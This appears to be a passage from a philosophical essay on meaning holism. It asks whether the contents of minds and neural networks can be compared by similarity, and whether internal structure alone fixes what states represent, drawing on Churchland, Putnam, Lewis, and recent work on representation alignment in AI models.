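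Similarity of meaning doesn't account for translation, or for repeating what someone else said. If Ani's "dead" covers some people in deep comas and Sanjay's doesn't, she could say something true with "Nixon is dead" and he could repeat it and say something false. A holist might answer that people do sometimes misunderstand one another in this way, and that most of what they tell each other isn't about borderline cases. But how often this happens depends on how similar their contents are, so the holist needs a way to measure similarity.

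### Counting shared beliefs

The obvious measure of similarity is how many beliefs two people share. If Ani and Sanjay each have a hundred beliefs about squirrels and share ninety of them, their squirrel concepts are presumably very similar.

But this count faces the same problem as Lewis's list of inferences. On the strongest form of holism, Ani and Sanjay don't share the concept *animal* or any beliefs, so the count is zero, not ninety. The holist could instead count beliefs that are nearly the same, but the count was supposed to explain what makes beliefs nearly the same.

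A two-factor theorist like Block can avoid this problem by matching beliefs according to what would make them true. Ani's and Sanjay's beliefs match because each requires squirrels to be animals, however differently the two of them think about animals. But the matching then relies entirely on the outer factor, the part of the theory that isn't holistic.

Even if we could count shared beliefs, the number might be embarrassingly low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has never been to Omaha and someone who grew up there will have very different sets of beliefs about it. They may share only a handful, yet they can talk about Omaha without difficulty. Counting only the beliefs relevant to a particular conversation would make the overlap look larger, but then two people's concepts of Omaha would be similar when they talk about the weather and perhaps not when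 they talk about where to eat.

### Churchland's state spaces

Paul Churchland hoped to measure similarity without counting beliefs. In his *state-space semantics*, a concept corresponds to a position in a space of possible patterns of activity in a neural network, and concepts are similar if their positions are close together. He illustrated this with a space for faces, in which faces that look alike are close together. He drew the space with three dimensions, but thought the one people use probably has at least twenty.

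Fodor and Lepore asked where the dimensions come from. Suppose one dimension of the face space is the width of the nose. If we replaced it with the person's weight, the distances would no longer match how alike the faces look. The geometry doesn't determine which dimension is right. It also doesn't determine whether *apple* belongs in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or *red* belongs in a space of fruits, because typical red is the colour of apples.

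The dimensions also need content. If *dog* gets its content from its position along dimensions like furriness, the furriness dimension can't get its content from its relation to *dog* without circularity. Churchland could say that the dimension is about furriness because furry things cause activity along it. But then an atomist will ask why *dog* can't be about dogs because dogs cause it, which would make its position in the space unnecessary. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland was tacitly assuming that only sensory properties could be dimensions, and they thought this kind of empiricism hopeless. Prinz (2012), in *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, thinks it is less hopeless than both sides supposed and might rescue Churchland from some of Fodor and Lepore's objections, though it brings other problems.

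Their other objection is about *collateral information*, meaning beliefs about a thing that vary between people who seem to share the concept of it. Suppose you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara and mine doesn't. Churchland's geometry defines distance only between points in the same space, so it doesn't define how similar our concepts of Nebraska are. People can also agree on the dimensions and weight them differently. You and I might both notice how well read philosophers and engineers are, but I might think it matters only for philosophers and you only for engineers.

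### Colours in differently built networks

In 1998 Churchland replied that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other points in its space, together with its causal links to the environment, and not from its position relative to the axes. If he is right, one can compare two spaces without first matching their dimensions, and Laakso and Cottrell showed how in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998).

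To compare two networks, they give both the same items and record the activations that each item produces. They then calculate the distance between every pair of items within each network and correlate the two lists of distances. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, describes a simple example of theirs. One network has a single unit and represents three things, A, B and C, as 0, 50 and 100. The other has two units and represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

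| Pair | Distance in the one-unit network | Distance in the two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. So the networks arrange the three things in much the same way, even though one space is a line and the other is a plane. Rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching either space would not change the correlation.

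For their main experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They thought of the networks as belonging to different species with different senses, and gave them the samples in four forms:

- *Real*: twelve numbers between 0 and 1, for the intensity of light at twelve wavelengths.
- *Binary*: the same readings as 96 ones and zeros.
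- *Gaussian*: the same readings again, with each one spread over five units.
- *Sequential*: only the three digits of the sample's place in the list, so that sample 245 became 0.2, 0.4, 0.5. This was enough to learn from because the list was in order of colour.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each form, all with three units in the hidden layer between input and output, and compared the activations of those units. Networks that had received the same form had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian forms were all above 0.8, and those involving the sequential form were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, they used only the real and sequential forms and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that received the same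 form had an average correlation of 0.93. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that they had found the measure of content similarity that Fodor and Lepore had demanded.

The result about size is impressive. The one about different senses is less so, because the real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. Only the sequential inputs were really different. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on real and on sequential inputs was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right. But these networks had learned to sort the colours, so it seems that two networks can give things the same labels while arranging them quite differently inside.

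Fodor and Lepore had a more basic complaint. They had asked how people with different *beliefs* could have similar concepts, and they thought Laakso and Cottrell had explained only how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Suppose my concept of a rock consists of its positions on three dimensions, hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Yours has the same positions, but you also have a dimension for how alive things are, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. My space fits inside yours, but our concepts of a rock hardly seem similar.

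This example may be less damaging to Laakso and Cottrell than to Churchland. Their method compares distances across the whole of each space, and rocks will be further from some things and nearer to others in your space than in mine. As long as the test items include turtles and other animals, the correlation will be lower, as it should be. But if the test used only rocks, bricks and pillows, it might show no difference between us. So the choice of test items now matters, as the choice of dimensions did before.

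Neuroscientists have since adopted a very similar method. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed it to relate brain activity to computational models without matching neurons to the model's units. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can mislead researchers about mechanisms, and think this may be why studies comparing primate vision with neural networks have contradicted one another.

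### Networks with different histories

Calvo Garzón objects that all of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned from the same colour samples, though in different forms. The problem of collateral information arises because people learn from different things. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs can both tell dogs from other animals, but they learned to do so from very different experience.

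Calvo Garzón illustrates this with a network that learns to add two numbers, each between 0.0 and 0.5 with one decimal place, which gives 36 possible pairs. A network can learn to add all of them from five pairs if those are well spread out, for example with sums of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Another network might be trained on fourteen pairs, most with sums between 0.2 and 0.4, and would need many more examples like these before it learned the same rule. Calvo Garzón expects the two networks to end up with quite different internal arrangements, and so with a low correlation, although both can add. He makes the same objection in his 2003 article, *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*.

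This is a prediction, and he did not train the networks to test it. Cottrell told him that the colour experiments were never meant to address the problem. But if the prediction is right, two systems that seem to share a concept will sometimes have very different contents on Laakso and Cottrell's measure. A holist could accept this and say that the breeder's concept of a dog really is very different from other people's. But that would be a strange reply from a holist who appealed to similarity to explain how such people understand each other.

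Calvo Garzón also argues that a match between two spaces would not show that their points are about the same things. If one network's word for *rabbit* stood for whole rabbits and another's stood for large undetached parts of rabbits, the distances in the two networks could still correspond. Two separate problems are whether anything else about a system's structure could rule out such a difference, and how to match two systems without knowing which item produced which activation.

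### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod and colleagues think that word vectors avoid most of these difficulties. In a simple model that counts which words occur near each other, a dimension is how often a word occurs near another word, such as "paws", rather than a property like furriness. In more advanced models, the dimensions usually have no simple description. So nobody has to decide which properties are basic enough to be dimensions.

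The cosine similarities for their made-up counts of "dog", "cat" and "bird" come from a simple calculation. One multiplies two words' counts column by column (for "paws", "bark" and "wing"), adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

dog and cat: (50×48 + 77×4 + 3×2) ÷ (91.9 × 48.2) = 2714 ÷ 4430 ≈ 0.61

cat and bird: (48×0 + 4×10 + 2×47) ÷ (48.2 × 48.1) = 134 ÷ 2318 ≈ 0.06

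Here 91.9 is the length of the vector for "dog", √(50² + 77² + 3²), and the other lengths are calculated the same way.

The choice of dimensions still matters. Removing the column for "bark" raises the similarity of "dog" and "cat" to almost exactly 1, and removing the column for "paws" instead raises the similarity of "cat" and "bird" from 0.06 to 0.62. A real model has far more columns, so losing one would make much less difference. Grindrod and colleagues regard the number of dimensions as a setting that researchers can adjust by seeing which models perform best.

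Grindrod and colleagues also prefer to compare words by their neighbours instead of their coordinates, and call this way of understanding meaning *differential*. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both spaces represent it in the same way, even if one has more dimensions. An instability objection should then worry us only if a word's neighbours change, since its coordinates can change without affecting which words are near it.

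To see how much neighbours change, they began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but so repetitive that it uses only 5,317 different words. They counted the words that occurred within ten places of each word and calculated the similarities. The nearest neighbours of "know" were "understand", "it", "see", "think" and "feel". They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and repeated the calculations.

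"Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. Adding the story changed all of the word's similarity scores slightly (its similarity to "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528), but its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same. "Glass" occurs only twice in the novel, where its nearest neighbours were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". The story is set in a café and uses "glass" five times. After it was added, the word's nearest neighbours were "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

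Grindrod and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale using Word2vec. They trained one model on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words. "Can" kept the same ten nearest neighbours, although the last two swapped places. "Atomism" occurs nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia. It kept seven of its ten nearest neighbours, but "common-sense", "stoics" and "metaphysics" replaced "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics". Some of these changes may be due to chance, because Word2vec starts from random weights and gives slightly different results each time it is trained on the same text.

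These results help holists because they suggest that a system in which everything depends on everything else can absorb a lot of new material without changing much, especially for words in common use. Grindrod and colleagues see the remaining instability as a virtue, since "glass" should change when people start using it mainly for something to drink from. Their approach also avoids the circularity of counting shared beliefs. One can identify words by their spelling and check that "understand" is near "know" in both models, without first deciding whether "understand" means the same in both.

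But the neighbour lists are still a matter of similarity in a chosen respect, since someone has to decide, for example, how long they should be. "Can" kept exactly the same meaning when the philosophy was added if a word's meaning is its eight nearest neighbours in order, but not if it is the ten nearest. Where a list does stay exactly the same, as with "know", the stability comes from the fact that many slightly different patterns of use produce the same list, much as many different sets of votes elect the same candidate, and not from similarity. This is close to Jackman's kind of holism, which doesn't need to replace sameness with similarity.

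The lists also show that the models capture similarity in the surroundings where people use words, and words with opposite meanings often occur in similar surroundings. One of the nearest neighbours of "can" is "must", with a similarity of 0.89, but someone who hears "you must leave" will probably do something different from someone who hears "you can leave". The neighbours of "atomism" include "aristotelian" and "stoics", although Aristotle and the Stoics both rejected atomism. If Ani and Sanjay's meanings differed as much as "can" and "must" do, they would misunderstand each other all the time.

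Grindrod and colleagues give two answers to the question of how similar two people's meanings have to be. The first is that communication succeeds by degrees. For example, you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you cook marrowfat peas, which I don't like. We meant slightly different things all along, but this time the difference mattered. The second is that researchers could find out how much similarity is enough by observing when people complain that a conversation has gone wrong. This seems sensible, but researchers would have to measure similarity separately and then show that it predicts which conversations fail. If Ani and Sanjay count as similar enough *because* their conversations go well, similarity can't explain why those conversations go well. The experiments with Stein and Wikipedia didn't test this, since they didn't involve any conversations.

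### Whether large models converge

Laakso and Cottrell's networks had at most ten hidden units, but in 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed something similar about large AI models, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that as models get bigger and better, their internal representations converge on a single one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This is supposed to happen even if the models have different designs, or if one learns from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by checking whether two models place the same items close together. If they are right, holists might hope that any two systems that know enough about the world will have similar contents, however different their histories.

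Later tests support part of this. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) calibrated the scores by working out how similar two models would look if their inputs were paired at random. Much of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces came from the size of the models. After calibration, the spaces still matched in which items were near each other. For example, squirrels might be close to chipmunks in both models' spaces, but at different distances from bridges.

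*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports instead that models that handle both images and text agree about relations between distant items as well as close ones, and that this agreement generally increases as the models become more capable. But the agreement is much weaker when the test requires the actual distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It proves that, in a simplified setting, two learners with different training objectives will, given enough data, agree on the order of the distances but not on the distances themselves. For example, one might place three pairs of items 1, 2 and 3 units apart, while the other places them 1, 4 and 9 units apart.

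The contents of these two learners match perfectly by a measure that looks only at order, but not by a stricter one. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature on such measures "hopelessly replete with competing methods", and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging towards. Fodor and Lepore would have expected this. But it doesn't follow that all the measures are equally good, because one of them might predict what models do much better than the rest.

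A high score may also have little to do with meaning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using *centred kernel alignment*, a common measure that scores how similarly two models arrange a set of inputs, from 0 to 1. Trained models scored 0.612 with one another, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. This is probably because networks of the same general design treat their inputs in similar ways from the start, and training makes them less alike. Hardly anyone would say that untrained networks have similar thoughts, or any thoughts at all, so this measure can't by itself be a measure of similar content.

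*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined what the similarity consists of. In three of the four models it tested, concepts on the same topic formed clear clusters, but synonyms that look nothing alike formed them in only one. This suggests that the representations in most of these models reflect which words occur together more closely than which words mean the same. The neighbours of "can" and "atomism" showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

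*Convergence Without Understanding* also found that models with similar representations can still reason differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual systems are much alike across species even though the animals use what they see differently. This result is awkward for a holist who thinks that content comes from inference. If two models arrange their concepts in the same way but draw different conclusions with them, the holist has to say that their contents differ in the respect that matters most, even if their similarity score is high.

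## Can internal structure alone settle what a state represents?

Suppose two models did match, both in how they arrange their concepts and in the conclusions they draw with them. A holist could then say that their states have the same content, but this would leave open what that content is. If content comes only from the relations among a system's states, those relations have to make one state about squirrels and another about bridges. An argument about physics from the 1920s and one about language from the 1980s both suggest that relations can't do this by themselves.

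### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that, apart from our own experiences, we know only the structure of the physical world. He reasoned that different experiences have different causes, so we can infer how the causes relate to one another without knowing what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would hardly be knowledge of the world.

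Suppose a structure has three places, and a relation holds from the first place to the second, from the second to the third, and nowhere else. Any three things have this structure, because logicians count any set of ordered pairs as a relation. Given an acorn, the Moon and Ani's umbrella, for example, the set {(acorn, Moon), (Moon, umbrella)} is a relation that holds from the acorn to the Moon, from the Moon to the umbrella, and nowhere else. So if we know only that some relation arranges things in this pattern, we know only that there are at least three things. Russell conceded this point in a letter to Newman.

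The same problem arises for concepts. Suppose Ani infers "rodent" from "squirrel" and "animal" from "rodent". If her concepts were about any three things related in the same pattern, by any relation at all, they would be about the acorn, the Moon and the umbrella just as much as about squirrels, rodents and animals. Her inferences are real processes in her head, so not just any three of her brain states have this structure. But nothing similar limits which things outside her head can match it.

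### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam's argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), starts from whole sentences and whether they are true. Suppose a park contains a squirrel called Rufus, a dog called Rex, and the Old Bridge. Only Rufus climbs, and Rex chases Rufus. Now shift what every word refers to, from the squirrel to the dog, from the dog to the bridge, and from the bridge to the squirrel:

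| Word | Ordinary reading | Scrambled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rufus" | the squirrel | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the bridge |
| "the Old Bridge" | the bridge | the squirrel |
| "climbs" | true of the squirrel | true of the dog |
| "chases" | holds from the dog to the squirrel | holds from the bridge to the dog |

"Rex chases Rufus" is still true on the scrambled reading, because "Rex" now refers to the bridge, "Rufus" to the dog, and "chases" to a relation that holds from the bridge to the dog. "Rex climbs" is still false. The same method works for any one-to-one rearrangement π of the things in the world. A name that referred to x now refers to π(x), and a predicate that was true of x is now true of π(x), with relations changed in the same way. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so the scrambled reading fits Ani's inferences exactly as well as the ordinary one.

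Specifying which sentences would be true in other circumstances doesn't settle what their words refer to, because one can reassign the referents differently for each circumstance. Putnam reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world.

### Natural properties and causal links

Nobody thinks that "cat" refers to cherries, so something must rule this reading out. Lewis proposed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that some properties are more natural than others, which makes them better candidates for words to refer to. Having a certain mass is perfectly natural, because things that share it are alike in a basic respect. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them using basic ones. The correct interpretation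 has to fit what people say and assign properties that are as natural as possible. Climbing is far more natural than what "climbs" stands for on the scrambled reading, which we can describe only by using the rearrangement.

Restricting the relations to natural ones also answers Newman's objection. Some relation trivially holds from the acorn to the Moon, from the Moon to the umbrella, and nowhere else among them, but the claim that a natural relation does so is not trivial and is probably false.

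Putnam had a reply to proposals like this. If someone adds "words refer to natural properties" to her theory, he can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with all the other words so that the new sentence also comes out true. Lewis answered that he was stating a condition the interpretation has to meet, not adding a sentence for it to make true. This seems right, because reinterpreting the words that state a condition doesn't change whether the condition is met, just as reinterpreting "strong enough" in an engineer's report doesn't change whether a bridge will hold.

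Lewis's condition doesn't settle every case. Positive and negative charge are presumably equally natural, so naturalness can't determine which is which. Being a squirrel is far removed from the properties of basic physics, so it may be only slightly more natural than being a squirrel or a chipmunk. Lewis also gives up the idea that internal relations are enough, since how natural climbing is doesn't depend on anything in Ani's head. But he thought a property is equally natural everywhere, so exact duplicates could still share any content that structure and naturalness fixed together.

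Causal links to the world can also rule out the scrambled reading. Ani's concept of Rufus is about the squirrel because the squirrel, not the dog, usually brings it to mind. Causal theories have problems too, but someone who also relies on internal structure may need only a few such links, because a rich structure can rule out most alternative readings by itself.

### Structures without symmetries

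How much a structure leaves open depends on its symmetries. A *symmetry* is a way of rearranging the elements that keeps all the relations among them the same. This graph has none, apart from leaving everything where it is:

```
A --- B --- C --- D --- E --- F
            |
            G
```

C is the only point with three neighbours. G is the only end point next to C, A is the only end point two steps from C, and F is the only one three steps away. B and D lie between points already identified. So if Sanjay has a copy of the graph with different letters or none, there is exactly one way to match his points with Ani's.

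If a structure has no symmetries, there is at most one way to match Ani's points with Sanjay's that preserves the relations among the points. Suppose f and g are two such matchings. Going from Ani's points to Sanjay's by f and back by g rearranges Ani's points without changing their relations. Because the structure has no symmetries, the only rearrangement that does this leaves every point where it is, so f and g must be the same.

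None of this determines what the graph represents. It could represent a tram network with seven stops or the carbon skeleton of 3-methylhexane, a hydrocarbon found in petrol. We can match each of Ani's points with one of Sanjay's without knowing whether either graph represents stops or atoms. If we learn that the graph maps the tram network and that the lines stand for track, there is only one way to match points with stops. So a lack of symmetry rules out Putnam's rearrangements only once something else, perhaps naturalness or a causal link, has fixed what the relations are.

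Where a structure has symmetries, a few links to the world may be enough to fix what its states represent. If we remove F, we can swap A with E and B with D without changing the graph. Identifying one stop, such as A, then settles all the others.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, prove a similar result for neural networks. Suppose two networks represent the same kind of data, and we want to match their internal states without knowing which states go with the same input. Under certain assumptions about the data and the networks, there is a unique correct matching if and only if the data have no symmetries. If data points cover a sphere evenly, any rotation leaves the overall pattern the same, so nothing determines the matching. Adding a cluster of points around one spot still allows rotations about that spot. Adding a smaller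 cluster elsewhere leaves only a mirror reflection, and a third cluster, off the mirror line, removes the reflection. Syrota and colleagues also show that most possible distributions of data have no symmetries, in the sense that a tiny change can remove any symmetry but can't create one where there was none.

Matching can still fail when the data are nearly symmetrical. In one experiment, Syrota and colleagues matched networks that compress photographs of faces into short lists of numbers and then reconstruct them. A face and its mirror image are about equally common in such photographs. The matching succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the failed runs, it paired most faces with their mirror images and at most 11% with themselves. These pairings were rearrangements of the kind Putnam described, since they preserved the relations among the faces but were wrong about nearly every face.

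The distances they compared were not purely internal either. The researchers measured how far apart two states were by how much the reconstructed picture changed on the way from one to the other. On two sets of small images, these distances correlated above 0.97 between networks that had been set up differently, while ordinary distances between activations correlated at only 0.71 and 0.61. An internalist can count the part of the network that reconstructs pictures as internal, but the researchers chose how to measure differences between pictures.

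### Matching colours without labels

Philosophers have long wondered whether one person might see red where another sees green, although both call tomatoes "red". In *Is my “red” your “red”?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked whether one group's colours can be matched with another's using only the relations among the colours. They had 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people who reported being colour-blind judge how different two colours looked, with pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. Each person judged only a small share of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers combined the answers of 128 people at a time.

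Laakso and Cottrell had compared networks by assuming that the same sample should match itself. Kawakita and colleagues dropped this assumption and looked for the matching that best preserved the distances, by minimising

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl.

D_ij is how different colours i and j look to one group, and D′_kl is how different colours k and l look to the other. Γ_ik is the weight that a proposed matching gives to pairing i with k. The sum is small if colours that look alike to one group are paired with colours that look alike to the other. The researchers used the colours' identities only afterwards, to check the result. On average over 20 random pairs of groups, the correct colour was among the best matches this often:

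| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The matching between typical and colour-blind groups failed even though their judgments were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of distances in one example. Greens and reds are close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others, which was probably enough to make the matching fail. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, the matching ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance. So a correlation like the ones Laakso and Cottrell reported doesn't show whether structure alone could identify the items.

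The results are evidence against a simple swap of red and green between people with typical vision. If such a swap were common, the best matching should have paired one group's reds with the other's greens. But the study compared only groups, so it couldn't reveal differences between individuals, as Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025). Comparing two people reliably would probably take more than 4,000 judgments from each.

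Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects that two people could have the same structure of colour experience and still see every colour differently. This is Newman's point again, since matching two structures pairs their elements but doesn't show that the paired elements have the same nature. Kawakita and colleagues come close to agreeing, as they treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They hold this partly because they had found, in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024), that a language model's judgments of colour similarity can also match those of people with typical vision, and they don't conclude that the model sees colours.

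Some sets of relations are not rich enough for this method. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used it to compare visual similarities among materials with similarities among people's descriptions of them. The two structures matched for broad categories of material but not for individual materials.

### Translating between text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a whole passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models usually assign quite different numbers to the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network called vec2vec to translate one model's embeddings into another's without training it on two embeddings of the same text. For each pair of models, they embedded a million short passages with one model and a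 different million with the other. Training rewarded vec2vec for producing translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, recovering the original embedding after translating it there and back, and preserving the similarities between passages.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on new passages, in batches of 8,192. Across 20 combinations of five models, 82% to 100% of translations were closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the batch. In six combinations, the models were already so alike that almost no translation was necessary. But when the Granite model's embeddings were compared with the GTR model's without translation, they were closest to the correct one no more often than chance. After vec2vec translated them, they were closest to the correct one 99% of the time.

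The method is less reliable further from its training material. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on the models. With CLIP, a model also trained on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training is also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. In one combination, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the models but only 1% with 10,000.

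Jha and colleagues also used vec2vec to recover information from embeddings whose source model was unknown. They translated embeddings of 50 company emails into the space of a model they could use, then reconstructed approximate text with an existing tool. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of the emails. This shows how much structure can do, but the method depends on a space whose contents are already known. Two unknown spaces would match just as well, but nobody could learn from the match what the emails were about. The researchers also knew that both models had processed English text.

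Matching models of different kinds is much harder. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched models trained on images with models trained on text, again without any paired pictures and captions. On average, about 15% of candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was, compared with 50% by chance. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, the figure was 0.06%. The matching was still good enough to classify 47% of pictures correctly in a standard test with ten categories. Adding even a few known pairs improved the matching considerably, as one would expect if structure mostly fixes what a state represents and a few links to the world fix the rest.

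### Measuring ambiguity

Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a measure of how ambiguous a representation is. Ambiguity is defined as H(I|R), the average uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains when one knows the representation R. It is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten interpretations are equally likely, and zero if only one is possible.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one per digit. Lässig then shuffled these units and tried to work out which digit each stood for, using only the similarities between their incoming connections. To do this, Lässig compared each network with an average of five networks whose labels were known, trying all 3,628,800 orders of the ten units to find the best fit.

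This correctly identified 38% of the units in networks Lässig had trained in the standard way, compared with 10% expected by chance. It identified all of the units in networks trained with *dropout*, which switches off some units at random during training. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits.

With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because similarity is symmetric and swapping the two units changes nothing. The method improved steadily as Lässig included more units. Lässig also trained a separate network to identify the units. It did much worse when it had only one unit's similarities to the others, without the others' similarities to one another. This fits the holist's view that an element's place depends on the whole structure.

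But the results are a problem for anyone who thinks this structure gives a unit its content. If it did, the unit for "7" in a standard network would be much less clearly about sevens than the same unit in a dropout network, although both respond to sevens equally well. A causal theorist would say both units are about sevens because sevens activate them. An internalist could answer that Lässig looked at only one layer at a time, and that the rest of a standard network might remove the ambiguity.

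Lässig recognises that the experiment measured ambiguity given a good deal of background information. The method relied on the assumption that the units stood for digits, and the comparison networks had known labels. Lässig suggests that a system trained on many kinds of network might work out this background from structure too. For dropout networks, Lässig reports distinguishing those trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy. Such a system would need less information about each new network, but it would still have learned from networks that someone had labelled.

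### Whether a role needs contents to start from

Internalists might say that all these tests involve the wrong relations. On their view, a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in, whether or not distances between states reveal that content to anyone else. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example of "and" to argue that inferences can give content to states only if they link states that already have content.

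The rules for inferring "A and B" from its parts and back again are only templates until A and B stand for something that can be true or false. An electronic circuit called an AND gate follows the same pattern:

| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

In some circuits, the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The same pattern could hold among lights that are on or off, and then nothing in it would be true or false. Even if we decide that the high and low states stand for truth and falsehood, we still have to choose which stands for which. If a high voltage means *true*, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the circuit computes "and". If a high voltage means *false*, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or".

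Applied to every state, the argument leads to a regress:

1. A state's inferential role gives it content only if the states it is linked to have content.
2. If those states also get their content from their roles, the states that they are linked to must have content too.
3. So either this goes on for ever, or some states get their content in another way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members wrote the same texts as English speakers do, a model trained on their texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This is like Putnam's rearrangement applied to a whole body of training text. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the two models' words still refer to different things because their training texts have different histories. An internalist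 can't give this reply, because the two models are internally identical.

A holist can object that step 1 makes it sound as though some contents must be fixed before others. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 together settle that x is 7 and y is 3, without either value being fixed first. A system's states might get their contents all at once in the same way. This answers the objection that fixing contents leads to an endless regress, but the equations have a unique solution only because we already know what "+", "−", "10" and "4" mean. If we didn't, any two numbers would satisfy the equations on some reading. Lewis's method for defining many new words together relies on old words for the same reason, and if every word were new, Newman's objection would apply again.

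Some internalists appeal to a match between internal structure and the structure of the world. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anders Søgaard holds that language models represent meanings because their vectors have nearly the same arrangement as people's perceptions and physical things do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this faces the same objection, since many unrelated things can share a structure. Søgaard's view is more plausible if one adds Lewis's condition that the match must use reasonably natural relations. A large structure without symmetries might meet that condition in only one way, in which case it wouldn't need a causal link for each concept. The rough match between images and text is some evidence that models have structures of this kind, but it is far too rough to distinguish squirrels from chipmunks.

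In *Twenty-First Excursus*, Chalmers defends internalism about some words without claiming that structure fixes their meaning. He calls a word narrow if internal duplicates must use it to refer to the same thing, leaving aside cases where they rely on how other people use it. "Water" isn't narrow, because a duplicate on Twin Earth would use it to refer to a different substance. But he sees no good reason to think that similar Twin Earth cases exist for "zero", "and", "friend", "cause" or "conscious".

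Justin Fisher imagined creatures whose brains work only because cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second, and others whose brains work only where there are no such rays. Two creatures, one of each kind, could briefly have physically identical brains while one was driving down a road and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers accepts that such creatures could have different thoughts, so he requires duplicates to share not just their physical state but also their dispositions to go from one state to another. Even for an internalist, then, the relations among a system's states may depend partly on its immediate surroundings.

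His duplicates also have the same conscious experiences. This gives an internalist a possible way to stop the regress. Some concepts might get their content from the experiences they are about, and inferences could then connect other concepts to these. A person's concept of red, for example, might be about red partly because of what seeing red is like. Content would then be internal but not purely structural. This approach would help with a language model only if the model had experiences. Otherwise, an internalist would have to find other states in the model that have content before inference connects them to the rest.

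## Do states inside AI models count as beliefs with stable content?

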